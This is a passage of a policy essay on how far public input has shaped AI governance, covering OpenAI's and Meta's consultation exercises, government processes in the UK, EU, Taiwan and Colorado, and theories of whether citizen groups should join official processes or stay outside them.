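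OpenAI looked for possible rule changes wherever people and the model disagreed. In one procedure, a model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the ranking closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether they agreed with the proposed rules.

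### Which changes did OpenAI accept?

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, accepting some and rejecting or postponing others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one accepted change. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the political topic, politician or party.

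The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October includes the new wording, under which the model should write a speech in favour of a candidate if a user asks for one. This probably makes the model more even-handed, because a vague rule leaves more room to help some politicians' supporters and refuse others. But the old rule already allowed such speeches, so the public made the rule clearer without changing what it permitted.

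OwnYourAI and LLMBase, a website about AI models, both report the same two proposals that OpenAI did not accept:

| What many participants wanted | OpenAI's response in August 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale | Still restricted in the October 2025 Model Spec |
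| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed until it had done more research and product work | Announced in October 2025, shelved in March 2026 |

The pattern resembles that in Spanish town halls, where councils more often carried out proposals that fitted their existing policy. OpenAI may still have been right, because participants saw one conversation at a time, and someone who approved of a letter to a single undecided voter may not have considered a million such letters. OpenAI says its separate rules on political campaigning also prohibit "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person checks them first.

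Both rejected proposals would have loosened the rules, so this survey suggests that the public can ask for fewer restrictions on what a chatbot may do for an individual user. A panel with the power to write the Model Spec might therefore have increased one of the risks that OpenAI was trying to limit. The 2023 survey about regulation, by contrast, supports the many people who want lay participation in AI and expect it to make companies more careful.

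### Who decided about erotica?

OpenAI postponed erotica, then announced within weeks that it would allow it for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports how the chief executive defended the decision against critics. The survey may have encouraged him, but according to OwnYourAI the company had already intended to do this, so the participants had mostly supported what it already wanted.

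After two delays, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its plan for an erotic ChatGPT in March 2026 because staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A large share of the participants had supported the idea, but their support did not outweigh the objections of people with more influence over the company.

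Customers had more influence than the survey participants. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who were attached to GPT-4o complained loudly, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Unlike the survey participants, subscribers could put pressure on the company by cancelling.

### Less say over the more important rules

When OpenAI published the survey, it said changes based on public input would be less likely to be adopted "the higher up the hierarchy they go".

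The hierarchy determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the rules into two broad kinds. Hard rules are at the top and apply whatever a user or business customer says. They cover matters such as weapons, physical harm and breaking the law. Defaults are lower down and apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a model avoids abusive language by default, but it can insult a user who asks for a comic roast.

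A company could reasonably be more cautious about using a survey to change its hard rules than to set a default tone. Users can ask for another tone if the default doesn't suit them, but no user's settings can protect the other people who may die if the company weakens a rule about biological weapons. A sample of 1,000 people who spent a short time ranking answers is a poor basis for weakening such a rule.

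The public then has most influence over settings that users could change themselves, and least over rules that nobody outside the company can change, where a right to be heard would matter more. The political content rule is one of these rules, since it had the highest level of authority in the October 2025 version. OpenAI accepted the public's clarification of that rule, but not the proposal to change what it forbids.

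Even complete control over the Model Spec would not give the public control over frontier risk, because OpenAI deals with dangerous capabilities in a separate document, its safety framework. Staff from different departments approve changes to the Model Spec, and public feedback is one of the things they consider. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, but it counts complaints and online forms along with organised surveys, so it is hard to tell how much the surveys contributed.

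OpenAI published its survey data, so outsiders can look for proposals that the company might have missed or avoided. In January 2026 it also released the criteria for a good answer that participants had rated during the study, some ready-made and others written by the participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained after unclear and irrelevant ones were removed. The criteria often conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured both leaving out religious commentary and including the Islamic context.

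The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. People's preferences evidently differ a good deal, so a company that follows the average will still disappoint many of them. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria as a research tool and stress that they represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

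### Meta's forums and the industry's shared one

Meta has used a more demanding method, deliberative polls like Japan's on nuclear power, in which participants discuss the issues in groups and question experts. It has run these polls, which it calls community forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Most accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations or seem human, as long as it told them so.

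Meta's forum gives better evidence of considered opinion than a quick survey, because participants heard objections before giving their final answers. But the questions suited Meta's plans. They concerned chatbots that remember people and sound human, which the company wanted to build, and participants mostly asked for disclosure. Meta said it would use the results in developing its AI, but it did not publish its rules from before and after the forum, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results changed what it built.

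In November 2025 several companies, including Meta, took part in a joint forum with the Stanford laboratory, where 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for a user. Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks but more cautious about their use in medicine and finance. They wanted agents to ask for approval before completing an action, and preferred that agents ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them. The organisers planned another round for 2026.

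If a single company makes its agent ask for approval at every step, customers may move to a rival whose agent is quicker. A shared forum helps because companies that hear the same answer from the same people could all adopt the rule without losing customers to each other. The forum did not commit them to do so, however, and no one has publicly traced a product change to it. Asking before spending money is also an obvious feature, and some companies had built agents that did so before the forum met.

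Meta has also helped collect a much larger set of opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents 233,319 comparisons that people in five countries made between AI answers, and anyone can download the data. The paper's most useful finding for public participation is that AI models tend to produce very similar answers, and people who must choose among similar answers cannot express how much their values differ. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in its survey by writing answers from different points of view. But the answers all came from a chatbot, so none could represent the view that the chatbot should not exist.

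### Could anyone have stopped a model?

The table applies three of the four tests to the main exercises.

| Exercise | Did a decision change? | Could participants refuse the project? | Did the company have to answer or comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP's survey with OpenAI, 2023 | None that can be traced to it | No, moderators removed that option | It had promised an answer and gave one |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | One principle in Claude 3 | No | No |
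| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | None that outsiders can confirm | No | No |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Clearer wording on political content, among other changes | No | No, but it published its reasons |
| Joint forum on AI agents, 2025 | None that outsiders can confirm | No | No |

Participants in all five exercises remained free to criticise the companies afterwards. That freedom matters less than it did in Kentucky or Sweden, because a researcher had recruited these participants as individuals, with no organisation behind them. The exercises did not weaken any opposition, because none took part. A greater concern is how companies use the results. OpenAI says that a key aim of its work is to make the way it shapes its models more legitimate and, to its credit, concedes that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. The work has given its model rules slightly better public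 backing, but that backing does not extend to its decisions about which models are safe enough to release.

None of the five let the public decide on a risk threshold, a training run or a release. The 2023 survey came closest because it asked about safety in general, and participants used it to call for regulation and oversight. OpenAI could not have enacted regulation, but it could have offered outsiders some oversight of its next release.

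The companies have given several reasons for keeping the scope of public input narrow. One technical reason is that training on principles can only teach a model to prefer some answers to others, so Anthropic's method could not use a rule about when to release the model. This explains why that experiment left release out, but a company can ask a panel about release without training anything.

OpenAI's main reason is that participants could not see the wider consequences of their requests. They judged individual answers without weighing, for instance, adults' freedom to read erotica against children's safety, and OpenAI says bigger changes need more deliberation and more expert advice. Participants in its survey did lack this wider view, but only because OpenAI designed the survey that way. The South Korean reactor panel and the Cambridge board both had time to study the evidence before deciding.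 Meta's forums have shown that AI companies can also pay for long discussions and expert answers when the subject is how a chatbot should behave.

The shortage of information is a stronger reason, because a panel on release would need to see test results that could help an attacker or a competitor, and a thousand people cannot keep such results secret. A panel on risk thresholds would not need those results. No AI company has yet asked the public how much added risk of a major cyberattack they would accept in return for a useful model, though people could discuss this without learning how to carry out an attack.

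## What has public input changed in government decisions on AI?

No AI company has asked people how much added risk they would accept in return for a more capable model. A government could ask them, and could make every company follow the answer. So far, governments and international bodies have taken most of their advice on frontier AI from experts, companies and associations. Lay people have mostly been involved in decisions about other uses of AI, such as fake adverts and police cameras.

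| Process | Subject | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Events before the UK's AI Safety Summit, 2023 | Frontier AI | Mainly companies, academics and associations |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | AI in general, during the summit on frontier AI | Lay people |
| Consultation on thresholds, 2024 | Frontier AI | Open to anyone, but many were specialists |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | General-purpose AI, including frontier models | Companies, associations and experts |
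| Consultation for the UN dialogue, 2026 | International AI policy | Mainly organisations |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Fraudulent online adverts | Lay people |
| Stanford's deliberative poll, 2025 | Automated decisions about consumers | Lay people |

### A summit for a hundred guests

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on frontier AI safety, at Bletchley Park. It limited the meeting to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, according to its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Members of the public could watch the keynote speeches online and join question-and-answer sessions with the prime minister's representative on X and the technology secretary on LinkedIn.

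Organised interests had much better access. The government counted 24 events, most of them with a minister present, and "hundreds" of individuals, businesses and other organisations in its summary of the preparations, also called *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It ran the four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. One of these events was a private roundtable, according to the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*.

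The government had set the summit's five objectives and limited its subject to the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it before these events. People at the events also raised bias, job losses and deepfakes. Officials recorded these concerns, but the government had already decided to leave such risks to other forums.

Contributors did get one thing they asked for. The summit commissioned a shared assessment of the scientific evidence on AI risk from a group of scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the prime minister had proposed such a report in a speech on 26 October, and he may have wanted it before anyone at the events asked. Even if the events gave him the idea, the credit would probably go to specialists.

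Lay people met outside the government's summit, in the People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, convened the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others (Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*). Its members came from across England and spent a week questioning experts and attending the AI Fringe, a series of public events that its organisers kept separate from the summit.

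The first recommendation of the People's Panel on AI was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Davies published the recommendations on 3 November, the day after the Bletchley summit ended, so the governments there could not have used them. Two weeks later, the organisers had found one outside reference to the panel, in a charity's account of an event on AI and climate change, and they asked readers to tell them about others (Connected by Data, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*).

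Two weeks is too short to judge a proposal for a world body. Even after a longer wait, the panel's influence would be hard to identify, because many politicians and researchers were already calling for such a body.

The panel's organisers have since gained better access to government than its members had. Jeni Tennison, executive director of Connected by Data, chairs an advisory panel on the British government's use of AI, which first met in March 2026 with a minister present (GDS, the Government Digital Service). The advisory panel's appointed members can press officials in person, but they are experts, and their subject is AI in public services.

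### A public consultation that reached the specialists

In 2024 researchers from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked who should set thresholds for frontier AI and how (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements in a survey, and 166 took part. They also opened a public consultation on an OECD website from late July to 1 October, so that anyone could raise points the survey had missed.

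Forty-five people took part in the consultation. They included Bengio, as well as Sara Hooker and Lennart Heim, who had both written well-known papers on the subject. At least three participants had also answered the expert survey. A contributor who signed as "Herp Derpingson" may have been a member of the public or a researcher using a pseudonym.

The organisers had advertised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, which mostly reach people who already follow AI policy. The questions would have put off many other people. The first was which publications on AI risk thresholds people had found useful, and the second was about thresholds based on computing power. Participants recommended 79 resources. Eleven participants named the same paper on risk thresholds, which Schuett had co-written.

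The answers to this consultation provide very little evidence of what the public thinks. It would still be unfair to call the consultation a failure, because the answers were informed and the organisers wanted them for a technical purpose.

In the larger survey, experts rated six possible sources of advice, including the public, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement with using the source) to 2 (strong agreement).

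| Who should provide input on thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts were mildly in favour of public input but ranked it last, well below input from the companies. But they firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54). They preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

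Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a better reason to exclude lay people from designing tests than from deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The survey listed four ways to justify a risk threshold: weighing costs against benefits, copying other industries, asking experts what they consider acceptable, and inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour such as driving. Experts were neutral about the last (−0.02), which is reasonable, since many people have to drive to get to work. The list did not include asking the public directly what risk it would accept, so the survey could not show whether experts would support doing so.

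Schuett and colleagues offer their findings as evidence for policymakers. No government had promised to act on either exercise.

### Who had the chairs' attention in Brussels?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more practical force. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including Bengio, to chair the drafting, which ran from autumn 2024 until July 2025.

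Nearly 1,000 participants from AI companies, other businesses, universities, associations and public bodies joined the drafting process. The AI Office also received about 430 submissions in a written consultation. The process had no specific role for lay people, so it was an unusually large consultation of organised interests.

Civil society groups complained that they had little time to read long drafts and little chance to speak in online meetings with hundreds of people. The companies that build the models had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, accused the Commission of giving those companies privileged access.

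The Commission had practical reasons to talk to the companies separately. The companies know how their models work, and the code is voluntary, so it would be of little use if none of them signed. Meta still refused to sign. The companies' knowledge and the need for their signatures also gave them bargaining power that no human rights group had, much like that of the agricultural colleges in Selznick's study.

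The groups also objected to the content of the third draft, which moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, to a list that companies only had to consider. The final code requires companies to take such wider harms into account when they look for risks, but it names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

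Outsiders can follow these changes because the AI Office published its drafts, but they can't easily tell whether a particular change came from civil society, a member state, a company or the chairs. A thousand participants helped write the code's procedure, but the code leaves each company to define how much risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

### A campaign for a place at the UN

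In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the first one took place in July 2026. Its co-chairs invited written submissions and held consultations in person and online.

Connected by Data and its allies proposed a "citizens' track". Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes how local and national assemblies around the world would discuss AI, and how international meetings would create "docking points" where leaders hear and engage with the results. The campaign also asks funders to pay for assemblies that cross national borders.

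The UN gave the campaigners a hearing, as it did everyone else who sent a submission, but it does not seem to have created the citizens' track at the first dialogue. On 31 July the campaigners published recommendations for the next dialogue, with practical steps to support such a track, and in September they were holding workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies (Citizens' Track on AI).

Adopting the proposal in full would also give lay people less power than its supporters hope. Davies writes that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock" and makes governance harder for special interests to capture. Docking points may not achieve this, since a government can listen to an assembly, discuss its conclusions and change nothing. The French climate convention had a much stronger promise from a president and still lost many of its proposals. The citizens' track could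 still bring in people from countries that have no AI developers and little influence at the summits, whose absence is a defect in the present arrangements.

### Taiwan and the fake adverts

The best-known case of lay influence on AI policy comes from Taiwan. Criminals there were using AI to make adverts in which famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, appeared to recommend investments. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, asked the public what to do about these adverts.

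The ministry used a format called an Alignment Assembly, which Tang had introduced the year before with the Collective Intelligence Project, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, a website about Tang's work, the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery selected a group of 447 that matched the country's demographics.

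They met online in 44 rooms of about ten. Tang explained in a talk that a participant had to convince the nine others in the room before an idea could go further. Language models then compared the transcripts from all the rooms to look for "packages that make everybody slightly happy and nobody very unhappy", Tang said in an interview on archive.tw (2025). Organisers read the package back to participants and experts during the meeting.

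The assembly proposed that platforms label unsigned adverts as probable scams and pay for losses caused by fake adverts they carry, and that the government slow down the services of companies that refuse to comply. Tang's website reports that 85% of the assembly agreed. In July 2024 parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and can make them liable for victims' losses.

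The law came four months after the assembly, which makes the assembly look very successful, but most of the evidence connecting the two comes from Tang, who ran the ministry that organised the assembly. In Spain, town hall staff were also reporting on their own institution's work when researchers asked them what had become of residents' proposals.

The timing also makes it unclear how much influence the assembly had. In 2023, a year before it met, Taiwan had already changed its securities law so that platforms could be liable for some fraudulent investment adverts. Tang favoured liability too, and in an undated interview on the Ministry of Digital Affairs' website compared it to pollution control, with platforms paying for the harm they spread. The 447 participants may have extended an existing policy to more kinds of adverts, or helped it through parliament, without changing its direction.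 The ministry's plans from before March 2024 would help to settle this.

In 2018 Jason Hsu, an opposition member of Taiwan's parliament, complained that officials could ignore vTaiwan, an earlier online forum for discussing new laws. Officials could also have ignored the 2024 assembly, but the government happened to agree with it, and the costs fell mostly on foreign companies such as Meta and Google. A government that asked its citizens whether to delay a model made by one of its country's largest companies would risk jobs and tax revenue.

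The method may also lose some opinions, and the 85% measures support only for the proposals that remained. Looking for a package that nobody much dislikes is a sensible way to find agreement among 447 people. But a proposal to ban political adverts altogether, or to stop companies from releasing tools that imitate faces, would have survived only if its supporters had persuaded a whole room and a language model had then classed it as compatible with the other proposals.

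Tang has since said that the ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk, with the people whom AI systems harm. If so, Taiwan uses lay panels in AI policy more than any other country, and some of its assemblies should soon deal with frontier risk. Tang left the ministry in May 2024, so someone who works there needs to confirm this claim.

### What can a control group show?

In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also runs Meta's community forums, held a poll in which American lay people discussed Colorado's AI law. The law covers software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job, a flat or medical care. As the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes, it does not deal with generative AI, so the poll was not about frontier risk.

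The laboratory recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. In a deliberative poll, a control group answers the same questions without joining the discussions. The comparison is useful because opinions about AI also change with the news. If both groups become more worried during the same weeks, the discussions probably did not cause it, whereas a change among the participants alone probably comes from what they heard.

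The Colorado groups had only 52 participants and 67 controls, so if researchers compared only the final answers, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. For the national groups, the threshold is about 9 points. Researchers could detect smaller changes by comparing each person's answers before and after.

A control group also can't show whether the poll influenced the law, because that would require comparing Colorado with an otherwise identical state whose politicians had not seen the results. Colorado passed the law in 2024 and, two months before the poll, postponed it under pressure from technology companies and the governor. Even if a university sends legislators a well-designed account of what informed voters think, they may choose not to read it.

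### Does the paperwork filter out refusal?

In these examples, lay people could suggest how to govern AI but had few chances to say a system should not exist. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the way public bodies keep records makes this worse. They call this the "legibility trap", taking "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for the way states simplify people and places into categories that officials can count.

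Pandey and Saxena argue that a public body can account only for what it has recorded, and that it chooses the categories for the record before it meets the public. These might include the number of meetings held or the concerns raised about privacy. A demand not to use the system at all doesn't fit those categories, so officials leave it out or turn it into something milder. Pandey and Saxena stress that this can happen even if every official is sincere, so they doubt that better-run meetings would help.

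The statement against AI that moderators removed from the Collective Intelligence Project's survey for OpenAI is a good illustration from outside government.

To test the idea, Pandey and Saxena read 22 contracts, evaluations, laws, meeting records and other documents about three American systems. They looked at who spoke in each document, how its writers described people's contributions, and which known demands were missing.

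Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software since August 2016 to score families when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county wrote that engaging the community had been "a priority", and it counted six meetings about the project. According to an evaluation, the participants were county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents do not show that any families scored by the software took part. Other researchers later interviewed such families and heard an objection to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children. The county's documents do not show that officials considered this objection.

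In Detroit the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. Opponents campaigned for years, and the activist Tawana Petty told a council meeting in September 2020 that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. One member explained that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think this turned a charge of racial injustice into a preference that the council could weigh against others.

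In 2021, the Detroit campaign won a law that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But the law makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the police decide when it applies. Petty warned that they could use the exception repeatedly.

### Why Oakland got further

Oakland, California, set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after residents fought a surveillance centre at the city's port. Under a later law, the council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering the commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe.

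Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped Oakland to partly escape the trap:

1. The right to refuse a technology was in the law before anyone proposed a particular one.
2. The commission was independent of the police.
3. The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove that it was harmful.
4. The city had to review the technology every year after approving it.

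Campaigners won these conditions through political pressure, before the city asked for anyone's advice. Oakland resembles Cambridge in 1976, where the review board could only make recommendations but the council could stop the research. Oakland's commission can't ban a technology either, but its advice is powerful because the council has to consider it before the police can go ahead. In 2019 the council banned city departments from using facial recognition, as Petty and her allies wanted Detroit to do.

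The escape was only partial because the police did not always cooperate. In 2021 a campaign group, Secure Justice, sued, claiming that the police and the city attorney had failed to give the commission documents it had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue the documents. The citizens' council in Prince William Sound, which monitored an oil company, was far better equipped because it had a guaranteed income and paid experts.

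### What documents cannot prove

The three cases make the legibility trap plausible, but the study claims more than its documents can show. An objection missing from the record may still have been discussed. Officials in Allegheny County, for example, may have argued about whether to use the software at all without writing it down. Interviews would help, although officials might remember being more open-minded than they were.

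Omissions from the record also can't explain a decision by themselves. Detroit's council heard Petty's demand in public, and a local radio station reported it. The council probably rejected the demand because most members wanted the police to keep the technology, and a fuller record seems unlikely to have changed their minds. The study also relies on that radio report for its account of the meeting, so it can't show what the council's own minutes left out.

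The evidence of what families in Allegheny wanted comes from other research. The 22 listed documents include one from a community group in Detroit and one from Oakland, but none from Allegheny. Both researchers read every document and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often they initially agreed, and they say that deciding what is absent from a record takes judgement.

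Pandey and Saxena also chose the three cases to show different ways the trap works, which is a reasonable way to develop an idea but can't show how common the problem is. All three cases are American and had organised opponents. They say a well-designed process that gave a community real control over a public AI system, without any legal power from outside, would refute their argument, but they found none in the research they reviewed.

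A stronger test would examine many public bodies that faced demands to abandon an AI system. Researchers could use recordings of the meetings to see which bodies included the demand in their written records, then compare how often bodies that did and did not include it dropped the system. If both groups dropped it equally often, better records would make such demands easier to find without making them more effective.

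## Should citizen groups join official processes or stay outside?

Oakland's campaigners won a law before they advised the city. Most citizen groups get an invitation to join an official process before they have won anything, and have to decide whether to accept.

A group that joins may see plans months before the public does and get to know the officials who write them. Sometimes it gets money, as the Swedish critics of the copper canister did. But if a group has ten active volunteers and sends three to monthly meetings, it has fewer people left to knock on doors. It may also have to keep what it learns secret.

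Joining also changes the group. *The Perils of Political Inclusion* (2003), a book chapter on environmental movements, describes how groups inside the state may have to moderate their positions and may acquire full-time staff, an internal hierarchy and fund-raising specialists. Paid staff can read a 400-page safety report, but their need for salaries makes it harder for the group to leave the process.

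### Young's activist and her deliberative democrat

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young turned this choice into a dialogue in a 2001 essay, republished in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young, 2014). One character, a deliberative democrat, thinks people in conflict should exchange reasons until they find a policy they can all accept. The other, an activist, thinks that in an unequal society such talks usually favour the powerful, so people who care about justice should mostly protest. He rejects violence against people but will boycott, occupy buildings and interrupt meetings.

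The democrat first suspects that the activist speaks for just another interest group, and an unreasonable one. He answers that he gives up time and money for a cause that brings him no special benefit, and that he can justify his tactics to anyone who asks. He then makes four claims, conceding a little more to her each time.

The activist's first objection is that officials and business leaders already deliberate politely among themselves behind closed doors, and that the people affected by their decisions should protest outside. The democrat can readily agree that such a meeting is unacceptable, because excluding those people fails her own standard too, and she may well join his protest.

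Even if the organisers let everyone take part, the activist says, people with money, free time and connections will still dominate. When Oregon consulted the public in the 1990s about health care for people on low incomes, those who took part were largely white, middle-class and healthy. The activist concludes that anyone who joins such a process lends it a legitimacy it hasn't earned. The democrat accepts the facts about who takes part, but she thinks somebody has to join and persuade the organisers to reach the people who are missing. In her view, protest can expose an injustice without building anything to replace it.

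The activist objects that even if everyone affected is included, the agenda still takes the most important decisions as given. Young's example is an American county that invites an anti-poverty group onto a welfare board after Congress has cut welfare rights. The board may decide where to put the welfare offices, but it can't add more or change who qualifies for help. The group refuses the seats and puts pressure on the state legislature instead. The democrat finds this unhelpful, since poor people need the law administered as fairly as possible in the meantime. Young thinks the democrat has no good answer to the activist's objection and can only propose separate forums, outside official policy-making and often opposed to it, where people can question the basic arrangements.

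Finally, the activist claims that even those forums may reach a false agreement, because everyone in them has absorbed the same assumptions. For instance, governments argue about which countries should cut greenhouse gases, but hardly anyone questions whether every family should have a private car. He therefore uses films, songs and mockery to disturb people's habits of thought.

The third claim is the most useful to a group that has been invited to join, because the group can check it by reading what the forum is allowed to decide. It closely fits the AI companies' exercises, since none of them allowed participants to refuse a model. The fourth claim is much harder to use, because campaigners can blame hidden assumptions for any agreement they dislike and nobody can prove them wrong.

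Young concluded that democracy needs both deliberation and activism, although they "cannot usually occur together" (quoted in Drake, 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*). Drake doubts that separate forums solve the problem, because their members eventually have to go back to the same people who rejected their starting point and who still hold most of the power. Members also have to stop being activists to take part, so the forums themselves risk co-opting them. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, by contrast, defends deliberative democracy against Young's activist.

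### When is pressure justified?

A practical answer comes from Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, who compares the problem to civil disobedience. People who break a law for the sake of justice usually try legal means first, and Fung asks something similar of anyone who believes in deliberation but lives in an unequal society. He gives four principles:

- **Fidelity:** stay committed to deliberation, and put up with a good deal of imperfection in it.
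- **Charity:** assume that the other side will argue in good faith until it shows otherwise.
- **Exhaustion:** make reasonable efforts at persuasion before using pressure.
- **Proportionality:** use more pressure the more firmly the other side refuses to deliberate.

If poor residents are missing from a meeting because nobody helped them attend, a group should recruit them. If an authority claims to be open-minded but won't discuss certain options, the group may bring in the press or organise a demonstration.

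These rules are sensible for a dispute that lasts years, but they work less well against a deadline. An AI company that plans to release a model in eight weeks can keep critics talking, even in good faith, until the model is out. A group that waits until it has exhausted persuasion will then be too late to influence the release. Groups in that position could reasonably ask the company to hold the release while they talk, and treat a refusal as a sign that persuasion has failed.

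Many experienced campaigners are suspicious even of well-run forums. *Activists' Views of Deliberation* (Levine and Nierras, 2007) records discussions with more than 60 people from at least 14 countries. José Benedito de Oliveira compared participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, to a party where citizens are allowed into the hallway but not the main room. Fatma Yusuf from South Africa complained that government members of one joint body there "hijack the issues". Levine and Nierras mostly chose activists who were already interested in democratic procedures, so other campaigners may well be more hostile.

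### Does the state need what the movement wants?

A fair forum is of limited use if the state can't accept the consequences of granting what a group asks for. John Dryzek and four colleagues studied this problem in *Green States and Social Movements* (2003), which compares environmental movements in the United States, Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom.

In *Designs for Environmental Discourse Revisited*, Dryzek lists what a state must do to survive: keep order at home, stay secure against other states and raise the money for both. A democracy with a market economy must also keep investors confident and persuade people who do badly in that economy to accept it, chiefly through the welfare state. On this view, a movement gains real power by entering the state if it can tie its aim to one of these needs. Otherwise, it is likely to get meetings but little power.

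Two older movements gained influence by joining the state, according to Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues (2002) in *Environmental Transformation of the State*. The rising business class wanted economic growth when states had begun to need it, and organised workers later wanted social protection when states needed to make capitalism acceptable. The environmental movement's record is more mixed.

| Country | How the state treated environmental groups | Environmental record up to about 2002 |
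|---|---|---|
| United States | Let them lobby like other interest groups | Pioneer around 1970, later a laggard |
| Norway | Funded them and gave them seats on committees | Overtook the United States |
| Germany | Long kept them out of policy-making but left them free to organise | In the lead by the end of the period |
| United Kingdom | Consulted a few moderate groups, and largely shut them out in the 1980s | Laggard |

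The American case fits the argument well. In 1970 President Nixon faced enormous protests against the Vietnam War, and environmental protection was a popular cause that his government could share with some of the protesters. Within a year the country had an Environmental Protection Agency and a much stronger Clean Air Act. When environmental rules later began to look expensive to business, environmental groups still had their Washington offices but won much less.

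German citizen groups had little access to official processes in the 1970s, so they built a mass movement against nuclear power, their own research institutes and a Green party. The party entered the federal government in 1998 and negotiated an end to nuclear power. By then German companies were making money from wind turbines and pollution control, which gave the state an economic reason to listen. Years of exclusion had left the movement with members and expertise that it could bring into government. In *Environmentalists, Nuclear Waste, and the Politics of Passive Exclusion in Germany*, Hunold uses the country's dispute over nuclear waste to test Dryzek's earlier warning that inclusion on the wrong terms can destroy independent public debate.

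Norway's experience counts against the conclusion that groups should stay outside official processes. Its groups were inside almost from the start, and the country still did better than the United States. However, their seats helped them very little on oil and gas, an industry that paid for much of the state and that Norway kept expanding.

Evidence from four countries can't prove a theory this broad. The theory is also easy to apply in hindsight, because someone who knows a movement won can nearly always find a state need that its aim served. Hausknost (2019), in *The environmental state and the glass ceiling of transformation*, doubts the hopeful part of the argument because he thinks states can't add sustainability to their basic needs without serious contradictions. But a later American example supports the theory's main point. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 after supporters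 presented it as a programme for jobs and domestic industry, and a new majority cut much of it in 2025.

### The French groups that refused to debate

In February 2009, seven French ministries asked the national commission for public debate, the CNDP, to organise a discussion on developing and regulating nanotechnology, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Nanotechnology means engineering materials at a scale of millionths of a millimetre. Meetings ran in cities across the country from October 2009 to February 2010.

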